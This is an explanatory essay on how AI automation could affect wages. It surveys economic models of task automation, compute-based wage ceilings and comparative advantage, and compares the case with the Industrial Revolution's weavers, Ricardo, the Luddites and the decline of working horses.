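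However, the profit motive is too general to predict what a company will build. A company seeking profit could sell AI that assists workers or AI that replaces them, depending on which customers will pay for. The profit motive also doesn't explain why OpenAI began as a non-profit, why Anthropic's co-founders pledged to give away most of their wealth, or why Mechanize committed itself to automating the whole economy before it had much of a business.

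The view that the industry wants profit is compatible with Lovely's, since he thinks the Obsoleting Project exists to benefit shareholders. On his account, replacing workers is a means to profit, so a company could abandon that goal for a more profitable one.

### How far the accounts fit together

The motives would be easier to tell apart if circumstances changed. The table shows how one would expect a developer to act in two situations, depending on its main motive.

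| What the developer wants most | If replacing workers stopped paying | If models stopped improving |
|---|---|---|
| To replace workers | Keep trying, even at a loss | Look for another way to automate work |
| To sell employers a threat | Find another pitch that employers believe | Keep selling the old pitch |
| Power | Use its data centres and data for something else | Tie customers and governments to what it has |
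| Superintelligence | Continue, if someone else will pay | Look for another route to it |
| Profit | Sell assistants, entertainment or advertising | Cut research and sell existing products |

Lovely expects that if progress stalled, the industry would look for new training methods. That would count against the sales-pitch and profit accounts, but it would not show that replacing workers was the aim, because developers who wanted superintelligence would do the same. A better test would be whether companies kept trying to replace workers when doing so became less profitable. Among the companies discussed so far, only Mechanize has given much reason to think it would.

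For now these motives mostly reinforce one another. A founder may hope for superintelligence, the investors may want a return, and a hospital may want a smaller payroll. The founder can pay for research with the investors' money, and the investors can get their return from the hospital's savings. Only the hospital needs to care whether radiologists keep their jobs, and even it may only want to spend less. The sceptics' view of what AI can do is harder to reconcile with these motives, because AI either can do a radiologist's job or it can't. But even AI that can't do the job can start this chain if the hospital believes the seller's claims.

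Pursuing superintelligence could also lead to the replacement of human workers without any customer asking for it. A system that could do all of an AI researcher's job would have to plan projects, write software, analyse results and explain them to colleagues. Those skills would cover much of ordinary office work, so a developer that cared only about research might still build something close to an Obsoleting Machine. It might instead build a system that is excellent at programming but poor at finding out what a client wants.

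## What happens to wages if machines can do every task

A machine that could do any job would affect wages in the same way whatever its developer's motive. Lovely expects output to soar and wages to collapse. Economists have built several models of this case, and most also predict soaring output, at least in the long run. The models differ on wages, mainly because they make different assumptions about the supply of chips and about the last few tasks that only people can do.

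### The task model

Economists who study automation treat production as a set of tasks that all have to get done. Suppose a batch of bread takes a baker four hours, one each for mixing, shaping, baking and selling. A machine that mixes and shapes halves the labour needed for each batch, which economists call the displacement effect. But each hour of the baker's work now produces twice as much bread, so it is worth more to the bakery unless the price of bread halves. This productivity effect raises demand for the tasks that remain. The baker's pay depends on which effect is larger.

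New technology can also create tasks. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who developed much of the modern theory, pointed out in a 2019 article for Project Syndicate that while machines were displacing American farm workers, growing industries were hiring people for clerical jobs and other new kinds of work.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give a reason to doubt that new tasks would protect workers from AGI. They divide work into very small tasks and argue that new jobs only recombine old tasks. A prompt engineer, for example, decides what output they want, writes an instruction, reads the result and judges it, all of which people did before chatbots existed. If machines could do each of those things, they could do the new job as soon as somebody invented it.

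Their model ranks the small tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Arithmetic is at the easy end, and walking over uneven ground is much harder. Over time machines can do tasks further and further up the ranking. Let *a* be the share of tasks they can do and K the number of machines per worker, where one machine does as much as one worker on any task it can do at all. If we set output without machines at 1 and use the paper's figure for how badly one task substitutes for another (an elasticity of 0.5), the model gives

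output = 1 / (a²/K + (1 − a)²)

wage = (output × (1 − a))²

until workers stop being scarce. The table shows the results with four machines per worker.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 20% | 1.54 | 1.51 | 98% |
| 40% | 2.50 | 2.25 | 90% |
| 60% | 4.00 | 2.56 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.71 | 1.99 | 42% |
| 80% | 5.00 | 1.00 | 20% |
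| 100% | 5.00 | 1.00 | 20% |

The productivity effect is larger than the displacement effect until machines can do about 55 per cent of tasks, where the wage peaks at 2.6 times its starting level. After that, displacement is larger and the wage falls. At 80 per cent, so few tasks are left for people that workers are no longer scarcer than machines, and a worker earns exactly what a machine earns. The wage is then back at its starting level, although a fifth of the tasks still need a person.

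More machines would postpone the fall in wages. With nine machines per worker, the wage is 3.24 when 80 per cent of tasks are automated. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment, in which investment raises wages by making workers scarce again. If machines can do every task, investment can't raise the wage, which is 1 however many machines there are.

They simulated four versions of this race. The five and twenty years come from Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate of when AGI might arrive.

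| Scenario | How machines take over tasks | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never all of them | Grow at roughly 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the end |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share quickly, but never all | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

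The paper's starting values imply that wages would be about 64 per cent below their starting level after a collapse. Output growth in the baseline AGI scenario would settle at 18 per cent a year. Korinek and Suh also calculated that if a government held back automation from year 14 of that scenario, wages would keep growing, but the economy would eventually produce only a small fraction of the output it could have had.

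### A ceiling on wages

An employer has no reason to pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same work. Let q be the number of chip-hours (one AI chip running for an hour) that a machine needs to do one hour of a person's work, and p the price of a chip-hour. The hourly wage w then has a ceiling:

w ≤ q × p

If a chip-hour costs $2 and a machine needs 20 chip-hours to do the bookkeeping a person does in an hour, a bookkeeper can earn at most $40 an hour. If better software cuts the requirement to one chip-hour, that maximum falls to $2, even though the bookkeeper is as good at the job as before and chips cost the same.

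*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models the switch in a similar way. While employers are switching to AI, the wage of replaceable workers equals the price of AI. Once AI is cheaper, those workers all move into building AI.

The ceiling on wages applies only to work that a machine does as well as a person and that customers will accept from a machine. Pay can be well below that ceiling if enough displaced workers compete for the same jobs.

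### Comparative advantage

The best-known reply to this argument is that chips might be too valuable to use for bookkeeping, leaving that work to people. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may become better than people at everything but still thinks most people could have well-paid jobs because of comparative advantage, an idea from trade theory. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from deals.

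Smith applies this to computing. Suppose a certain amount of computing power could produce $1,000 of value in an hour-long doctor's appointment, where a human doctor produces $200. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering, its owner would give up $1,000 by using it for the appointment. The human doctor therefore keeps the job despite producing only a fifth as much value in it.

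By the same reasoning, if chips are scarce and earn $50 an hour doing engineering, anyone who wants one for bookkeeping has to pay $50 an hour. At q = 1, the ceiling on the bookkeeper's wage is then $50 an hour, higher than it was when the machine was 20 times less efficient.

The machine is equally capable at $2 and at $50 an hour, so the price depends on how many chips there are relative to the valuable uses for them. While engineering firms are queuing for chips at $50 an hour, the price stays near $50. As manufacturers sell more chips, owners run out of $50 uses and turn to $40 ones, and the price keeps falling until it barely covers the cost of making and running another chip. If that cost is $2 an hour, the bookkeeper's wage ceiling is $2 again.

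Smith doesn't think abundance would have this effect. A richer society would want more of everything, so the value of AI's best uses would keep rising as the supply of chips grew. Chips are also hard to make, since the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, according to a rule of thumb called Rock's Law. But Korinek and Suh conclude that computing would earn very high returns only until people had built enough of it, and would then earn the same as any other capital. The big technology companies are trying to build enough, with $3 trillion of commitments. Scarce chips could still protect wages for years, perhaps for the rest of an older bookkeeper's career.

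*Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that comparative advantage doesn't predict the level of wages or the number of jobs. The theory would still hold if people kept only a handful of tasks at a fraction of today's pay. Am I Stronger Yet's *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* argues that the theory depends on simplifying assumptions that fail once AI is strong enough.

### Restrepo's model of the long run

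In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models what happens if AI can do all work and computing capacity keeps growing. The paper divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, while supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts or design, does not. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's result as a formal version of the argument that AI would have more valuable uses.

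In the model, machines end up working on every bottleneck task, though people may work on some of them too. This happens because computing keeps growing while the number of workers stays roughly fixed. If AI specialised in some bottlenecks and left the others entirely to people, as comparative advantage might suggest, the economy would soon have a huge amount of the machines' work and a shortage of the rest. Owners would then move some of their chips into the tasks left to people.

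Wages then settle at the value of the computing that a worker saves. People who do the same work as machines earn exactly q × p, the ceiling. People in supplementary jobs earn less, because at higher pay it would be worth using machines for those jobs too.

Better software alone need not reduce pay in the long run. If q halved for every task, a chip-hour would produce twice as much, its price measured in goods would double, and q × p would stay the same. Bookkeepers lose pay when q falls faster for bookkeeping than for other work.

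A wage of $2 an hour is also hard to judge without knowing what $2 would buy, since many prices would fall if machines did almost all work that cheaply. Restrepo argues that workers as a group could not lose from AGI, even if they got nothing from the machines. If their total pay were lower than before, a representative group of workers could set up a "no-AGI zone", produce everything as people did before AGI, and earn the old wages. In an efficient economy no such rearrangement can increase output, so total wages must be at least as high as they were.

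The proof assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A no-AGI zone would also need land for farms and electricity for ovens, and it would have to outbid the owners of data centres for both. Restrepo acknowledges this but thinks the danger is limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

In a preface to the 2026 version of his essay on Noahpinion, Smith writes that the real economic risk is AI using so much land and energy that people can't afford enough of either, and he favours some legal limit on data centres. Korinek and Suh added a fixed resource, such as minerals, to their business-as-usual scenario and assumed it received 10 per cent of income. In their model, wages peaked after about ten years, and after 25 years workers earned only as much as machines, although there were always some tasks that only people could do. Barnett (2025),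 in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that pay could fall below what a person needs to stay alive, as the market value of horses fell once motor vehicles arrived.

The proof also concerns total pay, so individual workers could still suffer severe losses. How they lose depends on what limits automation. If the software exists but chips are scarce, automation spreads gradually and workers have time to move to tasks that machines have not yet taken over. If chips are plentiful but the software is missing, a breakthrough can cut workers' pay almost at once, and the biggest drop comes when machines learn the last task that a group of workers could do.

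Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility" that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough, though Fortune (2026) reported this as Restrepo's argument. Whether it happens depends on how much of today's work turns out to be supplementary. If all work is bottleneck work, machines eventually do some of everything. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but in the paper nearly all income goes to the owners of computing, which is hardly a flattering result for the industry.

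### Weak links

Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti think that the tasks machines can't do, which they call weak links, will slow everything else down (*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, 2026). Jones gives an example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). People now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to compute.

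Their formula shows how strong the effect can be. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, output grows by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so free and unlimited software would raise output by less than 1 per cent. If AI did all the cognitive work that now earns a third of national income, at no cost and in unlimited amounts, output would rise by less than a fifth. The result is sensitive to σ. At 0.5 the gain from cognitive work is 50 per cent, and at 0.75 output more than triples.

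Weak links, the tasks machines can't do, slow growth but are very good for the people who do them. Suppose 5 per cent of tasks can never be automated, perhaps running a kindergarten classroom or comforting a patient with dementia at night. As machines make everything else nearly free, people spend almost all their money on that 5 per cent, and workers' share of income rises towards 100 per cent. If machines can also do the last 5 per cent, the share falls to zero.

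Jones and Tonetti simulated the future under two sets of assumptions. If automation continues at its historical pace, incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent above their existing trend. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

Jones and Tonetti's historical findings depend on ChatGPT's research tool, which they used to estimate how much work machines took over in each period. They call this a "heroic measurement". Their main finding is that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers across American private business. If ChatGPT's automation rate were twice the true one, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points.

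Many people in AI think the weak links will disappear much sooner. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest scenario Jones presented at a talk. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. An optimist can accept the formula and still expect a growth explosion by assuming that s is close to 1.

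In the short run, weak links may lower office workers' pay relative to everyone else's. In the most extreme projection in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, American output is 32 per cent higher by 2030 and pay in cognitive jobs is 11.5 per cent lower than it would have been without AI. Pay in other jobs grows faster than it would have, even though people leaving cognitive jobs move into them.

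### Rising wages and a shrinking share

Wages can rise for decades while labour's share of income falls towards zero, because the share is total pay divided by total output, and output can grow faster than pay. Suppose workers receive 60 per cent of national income, the number of workers stays the same, wages grow by 1 per cent a year and output grows by 10 per cent. After fifty years, wages are 64 per cent higher, output is 117 times as large, and workers receive less than 1 per cent of it.

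*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that more AI lowers labour's share of income whenever employers can easily substitute AI for workers, but can raise the real wage at the same time. In Restrepo's model, labour's share falls to zero because computing grows without limit while the number of brains does not.

The rest of the income goes to whoever owns the machines, which in Restrepo's model means the owners of computing power. A developer that rents its chips, as Anthropic does from SpaceX, would have to pay much of its revenue to their owner. Smith worries that a few owners could become "quadrillionaires" while a doctor or hairdresser got a 10 per cent rise, even if nobody lost their job.

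Mechanize's founders accept that full automation would make wages collapse, but argue in *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) that most people would still become vastly better off, because people also earn money from investments. This argument works for a retired couple whose pension fund owns shares in chip makers. Someone with no savings would depend on relatives or the state, and would have less political power to insist on support once nobody needed their work. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues more generally that wages would no longer be a reliable way of sharing out what the economy produces.

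*AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (Song, 2026) concludes that profits would also shrink to zero, so owners might not benefit either. This relies on the Marxist assumption that only human labour creates new value. Without that assumption the conclusion does not follow, since the owners of machines could go on selling to one another.

### Checking AI's work

Machines may produce work faster than people can check it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the scarcity of human checking will limit what AI adds to the economy. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time and experience. The gap between these costs widens as AI takes on longer and more complicated work. Pay for any work a computer can measure falls towards the cost of computing, however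 prestigious the job was, and the money goes to people who can judge the results and take responsibility for them.

The need to check AI's work raises the wage ceiling for people who do the same task. Suppose AI does an hour's bookkeeping for $2, but an accountant on $60 an hour needs ten minutes to check it. The checked work costs $12, so a bookkeeper whose work needs no checking can earn up to $12 for that hour. If checking costs more than the bookkeeper's wage, the employer is better off keeping the bookkeeper, unless it skips the checks. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to skip them, because a firm keeps the savings while other people bear part of the harm from mistakes.

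They also think human checking tends to undermine itself. People learn to judge work by doing it, usually in the junior jobs that AI replaces first. Meanwhile, experienced staff help build their own replacements by turning what they know into training data. A firm could therefore need a growing number of accountants while training fewer of them.

AI could check AI's work, but Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence, because similar systems tend to miss the same errors. The AI judge on the Remote Labor Index overrated the newest models, which suggests that human checks are still needed. However, checking is itself a task, so a machine that could do every task could check bookkeeping too. The argument therefore describes a period when machines can do most work but people can't yet trust them with it, and it doesn't show that this period would last.

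### What the models assume

Each model assumes an answer to whether machines will be able to do every task, so none of them can settle the question. Korinek and Suh argue that a human brain has finite computing power, which suggests a limit to how hard human tasks can be, but they also allow for the possibility that some tasks can never be automated. Waiting for evidence may not help much, because in the slower of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, an economy that eventually automates everything and one that never automates the last 3 per cent look the same for 75 years.

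The last tasks left to people will most likely be physical, since moving and handling things takes machines far more computing than mathematics does. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this difference to Restrepo's model and finds that, if it is large enough, people can keep some physical jobs for a very long time and labour's share of income stays above zero.

The growth of computing is uncertain too. The same paper puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10²² operations a second, and Restrepo puts a human brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. If a machine needed as much computing as a brain, the world's AI capacity could replace between ten thousand and ten million people. Matching a workforce of four billion would take roughly nine to nineteen doublings. Machines already do some work with far less computing than a brain uses, so the number of people they could replace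 may be much higher. Still, AGI could arrive while chips were scarce, in which case Smith's argument would hold for a while.

The last open question is how much people will pay for something because a person made or did it. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society chooses to keep human, such as priests and judges. In their model, enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even if machines could do everything. Restrepo is less sure that the preference would last, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch.

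Even a modest preference for services provided by humans could raise total pay substantially in a rich economy. Suppose workers receive 60 per cent of national income today, and people in an automated economy spend 10 per cent of their income on such services. If output grew tenfold, that 10 per cent would equal the whole of today's national income, so total pay would rise by two-thirds. But *On comparative advantage and AGI*, which gives entertainment, professional sport and companionship as examples, notes that nothing guarantees enough of these jobs for everyone who wants one. Pay in them is also likely to be very uneven, as it is in sport, where a few stars earn most of the money and most players have another job.

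## Comparisons with the Industrial Revolution

Nobody has built a machine that can do every task, so economists cannot check their models against one. Both sides of the argument turn to the Industrial Revolution, when Britain mechanised much of its manufacturing between roughly the 1760s and the 1830s. The usual comparison is reassuring because, although machines destroyed whole trades, new work appeared and later generations lived far better than the workers who lost them.

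The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest* reproduces a defence of machinery from the Industrial Revolution that makes the same argument. Its writer reasoned that cheaper thread would make cloth cheaper, so people would buy more cloth and there would be more work for both spinners and weavers. The writer then asked what right workers had to riot because a machine had made their branch of the trade cheaper.

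### Spinners and weavers

This was largely correct for spinning. In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton into yarn. By about 1795 it took 300, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Weavers still worked by hand, mostly on looms in their own cottages, and the flood of cheap yarn meant manufacturers needed many more of them. Former spinners were among the thousands who took up weaving.

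But some spinners were left permanently worse off. Allen (2017) points out in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* that women had spun in cottages all over England, and that the weaving boom mostly employed men. In farming districts, families that lost the wife's earnings had to live on potatoes and porridge, because a farm labourer's wage alone would no longer buy white bread and beef.

The number of handloom weavers grew from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Allen estimates that between 1793 and 1817 they earned nearly twice what they would have earned without the boom. Their high pay made it worthwhile to replace them. William Horrocks's power loom of 1802 averaged only 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, against 65 for a good handloom weaver, but Horrocks could still compete because his machines ran for longer hours and the women who worked them earned less than handloom weavers.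 Allen calculates that if weavers had earned ordinary pay, a power loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to compete, a speed that engineers did not reach until around 1820. OpenAI's choice of high-earning occupations for GDPval reflects a similar incentive, since expensive work is the most profitable to automate.

The weavers' pay then collapsed. Acemoglu and Johnson put it at 240 old pence (one pound) a week in 1806, 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaging across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

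| Year | Share of cotton cloth woven by power | Power looms | Handloom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 0% | Hundreds | 184,000 |
| 1812 | 1% | 2,400 | 208,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14,150 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |
| 1860 | 100% | 400,000 | 10,000 |

Handloom weavers had lost more than half their pay by 1820, when machines wove only a tenth of the cloth, so the power loom alone is unlikely to explain the fall. Overcrowding probably caused much of the early decline, since weaving was easy to learn and 56,000 more people were doing it than in 1806. The power loom better explains why pay never recovered.

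Hand weavers had few other jobs open to them. In 1820 cotton factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving, and their owners preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Some weavers also hated the idea of factory discipline, though Acemoglu and Johnson think the shortage of other work mattered at least as much. Work elsewhere eventually paid better, and by the middle of the century a building labourer in Lancashire earned three to four times as much as a hand weaver.

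Linen weavers in Ulster kept their handlooms longer because they were so poorly paid. When a man would weave for a shilling a day, manufacturers had little to gain from a power loom. The famine of the 1840s killed or drove out so many people that wages rose, and manufacturers then adopted power looms. This is an example of the wage ceiling in the economic models, in which people keep a job only while they cost less than the machine.

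### Why Ricardo changed his mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He admitted there that his opinions had undergone "a considerable change". Workers thought that machinery often harmed them, and Ricardo now wrote that this view was "not founded on prejudice and error".

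To make his case, he gave the example of a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays the workers. Each year the workers produce goods worth £15,000, leaving a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist puts half of them to work building a machine, while the other half produce goods worth £7,500. After he takes his usual £2,000 profit, £5,500 is left for wages. He is no poorer, because he now owns a machine worth £7,500, but he can employ fewer than half as many people as before.

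Ricardo argued that owners care about profit, while the number of workers they can employ depends on total output. A machine can maintain or raise profits while output falls. His example depends on the machine being introduced suddenly and at the workers' expense, but he said that inventions arrive gradually in practice. He also expected owners to invest their gains and eventually hire more people.

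Ricardo did not want governments to discourage machinery, because capital would then move abroad and employ nobody at home. He argued that capital that stayed would always create some jobs, since "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men". Lovely's Obsoleting Machine is, by definition, a machine that needs no such assistance. Ricardo had considered this possibility, and Acemoglu and Johnson quote an 1821 letter in which he wrote that if machinery could do all the work that labour did, "there would be no demand for labor".

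Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers probably changed Ricardo's mind. He had rejected the theoretical argument when the economist John Barton put it to him in 1817. In 1819 he joined a parliamentary committee on poor relief, and that August troops broke up a huge demonstration in Manchester, where many weavers were demanding political reform. The evidence is circumstantial, and nobody has established exactly when he changed his view.

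### What the Luddites asked for

The Luddites were English textile workers who, from 1811, broke machines in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. "Luddite" now means someone who dislikes new technology, but in Nottinghamshire, where the movement began, the Luddites were framework knitters, who made stockings and lace on knitting machines and so already depended on machinery for their living.

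The Luddites' declaration of 1 January 1812, reproduced in Marxists Internet Archive's *A Luddite Manifesto in Nottinghamshire, 1812*, lists the frames they intended to destroy: those that made "spurious articles", those whose owners paid less than the prices agreed between masters and workmen, and those whose owners did not pay in coin. By implication, they would spare the frames of an owner who made decent goods and paid the agreed rate in coin. The dispute was about pay and quality, much like the one between Hollywood's writers and producers in 2023.

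Luddites elsewhere objected more directly to being replaced. According to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*, skilled textile workers opposed employers who used machines to replace them and lower wages. They petitioned, held public protests and wrote to officials, and they also broke machines and threatened to kill informers. The government sent troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The government hanged 17 men after a special court sat in York in January 1813.

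### Engels' pause

The reassuring comparison is about workers in general, so average wages are stronger evidence against it than the fate of one or two trades. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) compared output per worker in Britain with real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living). Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s.

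Allen thinks the new technology caused the pause. Machines made capital more valuable while there was still too little of it, so profits rose from about 20 per cent of national income to more than 40 per cent, and labour's share fell from about 60 per cent to about half. Capitalists saved and invested much of this money. Once there was enough capital to go with the new technology, wages began to keep up with output. Korinek and Suh's race between automation and investment follows a similar logic.

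The economic historian Nicholas Crafts disputed much of this in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020). He calculated that, by Allen's own method, output per worker rose by 39 per cent, not 46. The figure of 12 per cent for wages also uses an older cost-of-living index, while Allen's own index gives 18 per cent. With both changes, output per worker grew about twice as much as wages, rather than the four times that writers on AI often cite.

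Crafts's main objection is that workers' living standards depend on wages relative to the prices of what they buy, such as bread and rent, while labour's share of national income depends on wages relative to the prices of what they produce. Britain made a lot of cotton cloth, which was quickly getting cheaper, so wages rose more when measured in British products than in workers' groceries. By the first measure, wages rose by about 65 per cent between 1780 and 1850, while output per worker rose by about 54 per cent. By this account, labour's share of income rose slightly between 1800 and 1860, and profits grew at the expense of landowners.

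He also thinks that workers did fairly well given how fast the population was growing. Between 1770 and 1820 Britain's population grew by 1.13 per cent a year, about three times as fast as before. He estimates that in earlier centuries growth on that scale would have cut real wages by about a quarter, but they rose by 12 per cent. Two other recent wage series show larger gains between 1780 and 1840, of 35 and 46.5 per cent. The first would nearly close the gap with output per worker, and the second would reverse it. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either series.

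Allen and Crafts agree that real wages grew very slowly for about half a century. Whether greedy employers or slow productivity growth was to blame matters for the comparison with AI. If Crafts is right, output per worker grew by less than 0.4 per cent a year before 1830, and the period is a poor guide to a technology that is supposed to make output rise rapidly. He advised economists looking for a case of rapid automation that badly hurt labour's share of income to "look elsewhere".

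### Why wages rose later

Acemoglu and Johnson offer a third explanation, which gives politics a larger role. They argue that automation alone tends to hurt workers, and that it later helped them because of two other changes. From about 1850, railways, heavy industry and modern factories created many new tasks in design, repair, maintenance and clerical work. Workers also gained the power to claim a share of the proceeds as voting rights and trade unions spread in the decades after 1832. Before then, fewer than a tenth of British men could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain together.

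Wages began to rise too early for new tasks and greater worker power to be the whole explanation. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that real wages were growing steadily by the late 1830s, when the new tasks were not yet widespread and most working men still had no vote. However, Allen's figures show that wages lagged behind output per worker until about 1860 and then grew faster, with wages rising 1.61 per cent a year and output per worker 1.03 per cent. This later period fits Acemoglu and Johnson's account well, but it also fits Allen's, in which capital had caught up by then. New tasks, stronger unions and more capital all arrived in the same decades, so their effects are hard to separate.

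The explanations lead to different expectations about AI. If investment ended the pause, the $3 trillion that technology companies have committed might eventually help workers, as long as people are still needed to work with the machines. If new tasks ended it, workers' prospects depend on whether AI creates tasks that people do better than machines. Bargaining power is the least certain to survive full automation, because workers could still vote, but a strike would not hurt an employer who didn't need them.

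### Job titles that did not exist in 1940

The best modern evidence that new kinds of work appear comes from the United States. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) linked the new job titles that the Census Bureau recorded over eight decades to data on what workers do and which inventions affect them. They found that most Americans now work in job specialties that appeared after 1940. The investment company Apollo gives the commonly quoted figure in its chart *60% of today's workers are employed in occupations that didn't exist* (2024).

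The chart's wording is a little misleading because a job title is much narrower than an occupation and, as Korinek and Suh argue, many new titles may only recombine old tasks. Even so, these jobs employed millions of people, as the reassuring comparison predicts.

In the same study, Autor and colleagues used patents to separate inventions that help workers from inventions that take over their tasks. Over the last four decades of their data, inventions that take over tasks reduced demand for labour more strongly than before, while the positive effect of inventions that help workers did not grow. The balance had therefore shifted towards automation before ChatGPT existed.

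New work also tends to go to different people from those who lost the old work. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work* (2026), Autor, Chin and colleagues found that people who do new work are younger, better educated and better paid than others in the same occupation and industry. MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers* reports that about 18 per cent of workers between 2011 and 2023 were in lines of work introduced since 1970, that people under 30 gain the most from new work, and that it appears more often in cities. A fifty-year-old bookkeeper in a small town is therefore less likely to get such work.

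NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* describes a life cycle in which a new kind of expertise earns higher pay at first and loses that premium as more people acquire it. In the past, other workers needed years of training to catch up. An AI model that could pick up the same expertise from a few thousand examples would make this cycle much shorter.

### A machine that could do the new jobs too

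Critics' main objection to the comparison is that AI could replace human thinking as well as muscle. The blogger Kevin Drum wrote in Jabberwocking's *Please God, no more about the Luddites* that the Industrial Revolution mostly replaced muscle, and people were still needed to do the thinking. An AI that could do anything a human brain can do, he argued, could also do any new jobs it gave rise to, better and more cheaply than people.

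In *The Technologist-Economist Disconnect* (2025), David Robusto, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, uses "plasticity" to mean how easily people can adapt a technology to new uses after its introduction. AI has more of this property than the machines of the Industrial Revolution did. A spinning jenny could only spin. The jobs that railways created lasted for generations because nobody could adapt a locomotive to lay track or sell tickets. Developers can retrain an AI model for a new task, so the jobs it creates may not last long enough for anyone to build a career on them.

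Drum's argument is nearly true by definition, as one of his readers complained in the comments. If a machine can do every job, then people will not be better than it at any job. The disagreement is about whether such a machine is coming, and history offers little evidence about that. Another reader made the better point that steam engines have been stronger than people for two centuries, yet millions of people in rich countries still do physical work, often because a person is cheaper or good enough. Mental work might survive in the same way, though probably at lower pay.

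Robusto's argument holds even if AI can't do everything, as long as it learns new tasks faster than people can retrain for them. The argument is stronger for work done on a computer, where Amodei expects gaps in AI's abilities to close quickly, than for nursing or plumbing.

David Autor and Simon Johnson think people could still use AI to create new work for humans. In Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers*, Johnson gives the example of nurse practitioners, who do much of what only doctors used to do. Autor describes a study in which clinicians with no experience of lung ultrasound got good images with the help of an AI tool. In both cases, technology or training let less qualified people do more valuable work. In the same article, Anton Korinek doubts that AGI would leave people many such roles. The ultrasound example supports Autor's view only as long as the tool needs a person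 to hold the probe and decide what to do next.

### Horses

Ricardo treated horses as a kind of machine. He wrote that a farmer with a hundred men might gain by dismissing fifty and feeding horses with the food those men had eaten. A century later, engines replaced horses. In the early 1980s Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, predicted that people's role in production would shrink as that of farm horses had when tractors arrived.

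The history of American horses makes the comparison uncomfortable. In a 2015 article in *Foreign Affairs*, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee reported that the country's population of horses and mules grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. Railways took over long journeys in the same decades, but horses were still needed to get people and goods to the station. The population had fallen to about 3 million by 1960, although an observer in 1900 could reasonably have concluded that new technology was good for horses.

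Demand for horses stayed high until engines became small and cheap enough for local haulage and ploughing. Wages follow roughly the same path in Korinek and Suh's model, where automation helps workers until machines can do most of what they do.

The comparison between workers and horses fails in several respects. Unlike horses, people can vote for governments that would tax the machines replacing them, and workers with pensions own a small part of the companies that make the machines. People can also learn new trades, as they did when they moved from farms to factories and from factories to offices. Owners stopped breeding horses when the work disappeared, whereas people who lost their work would still need to eat.

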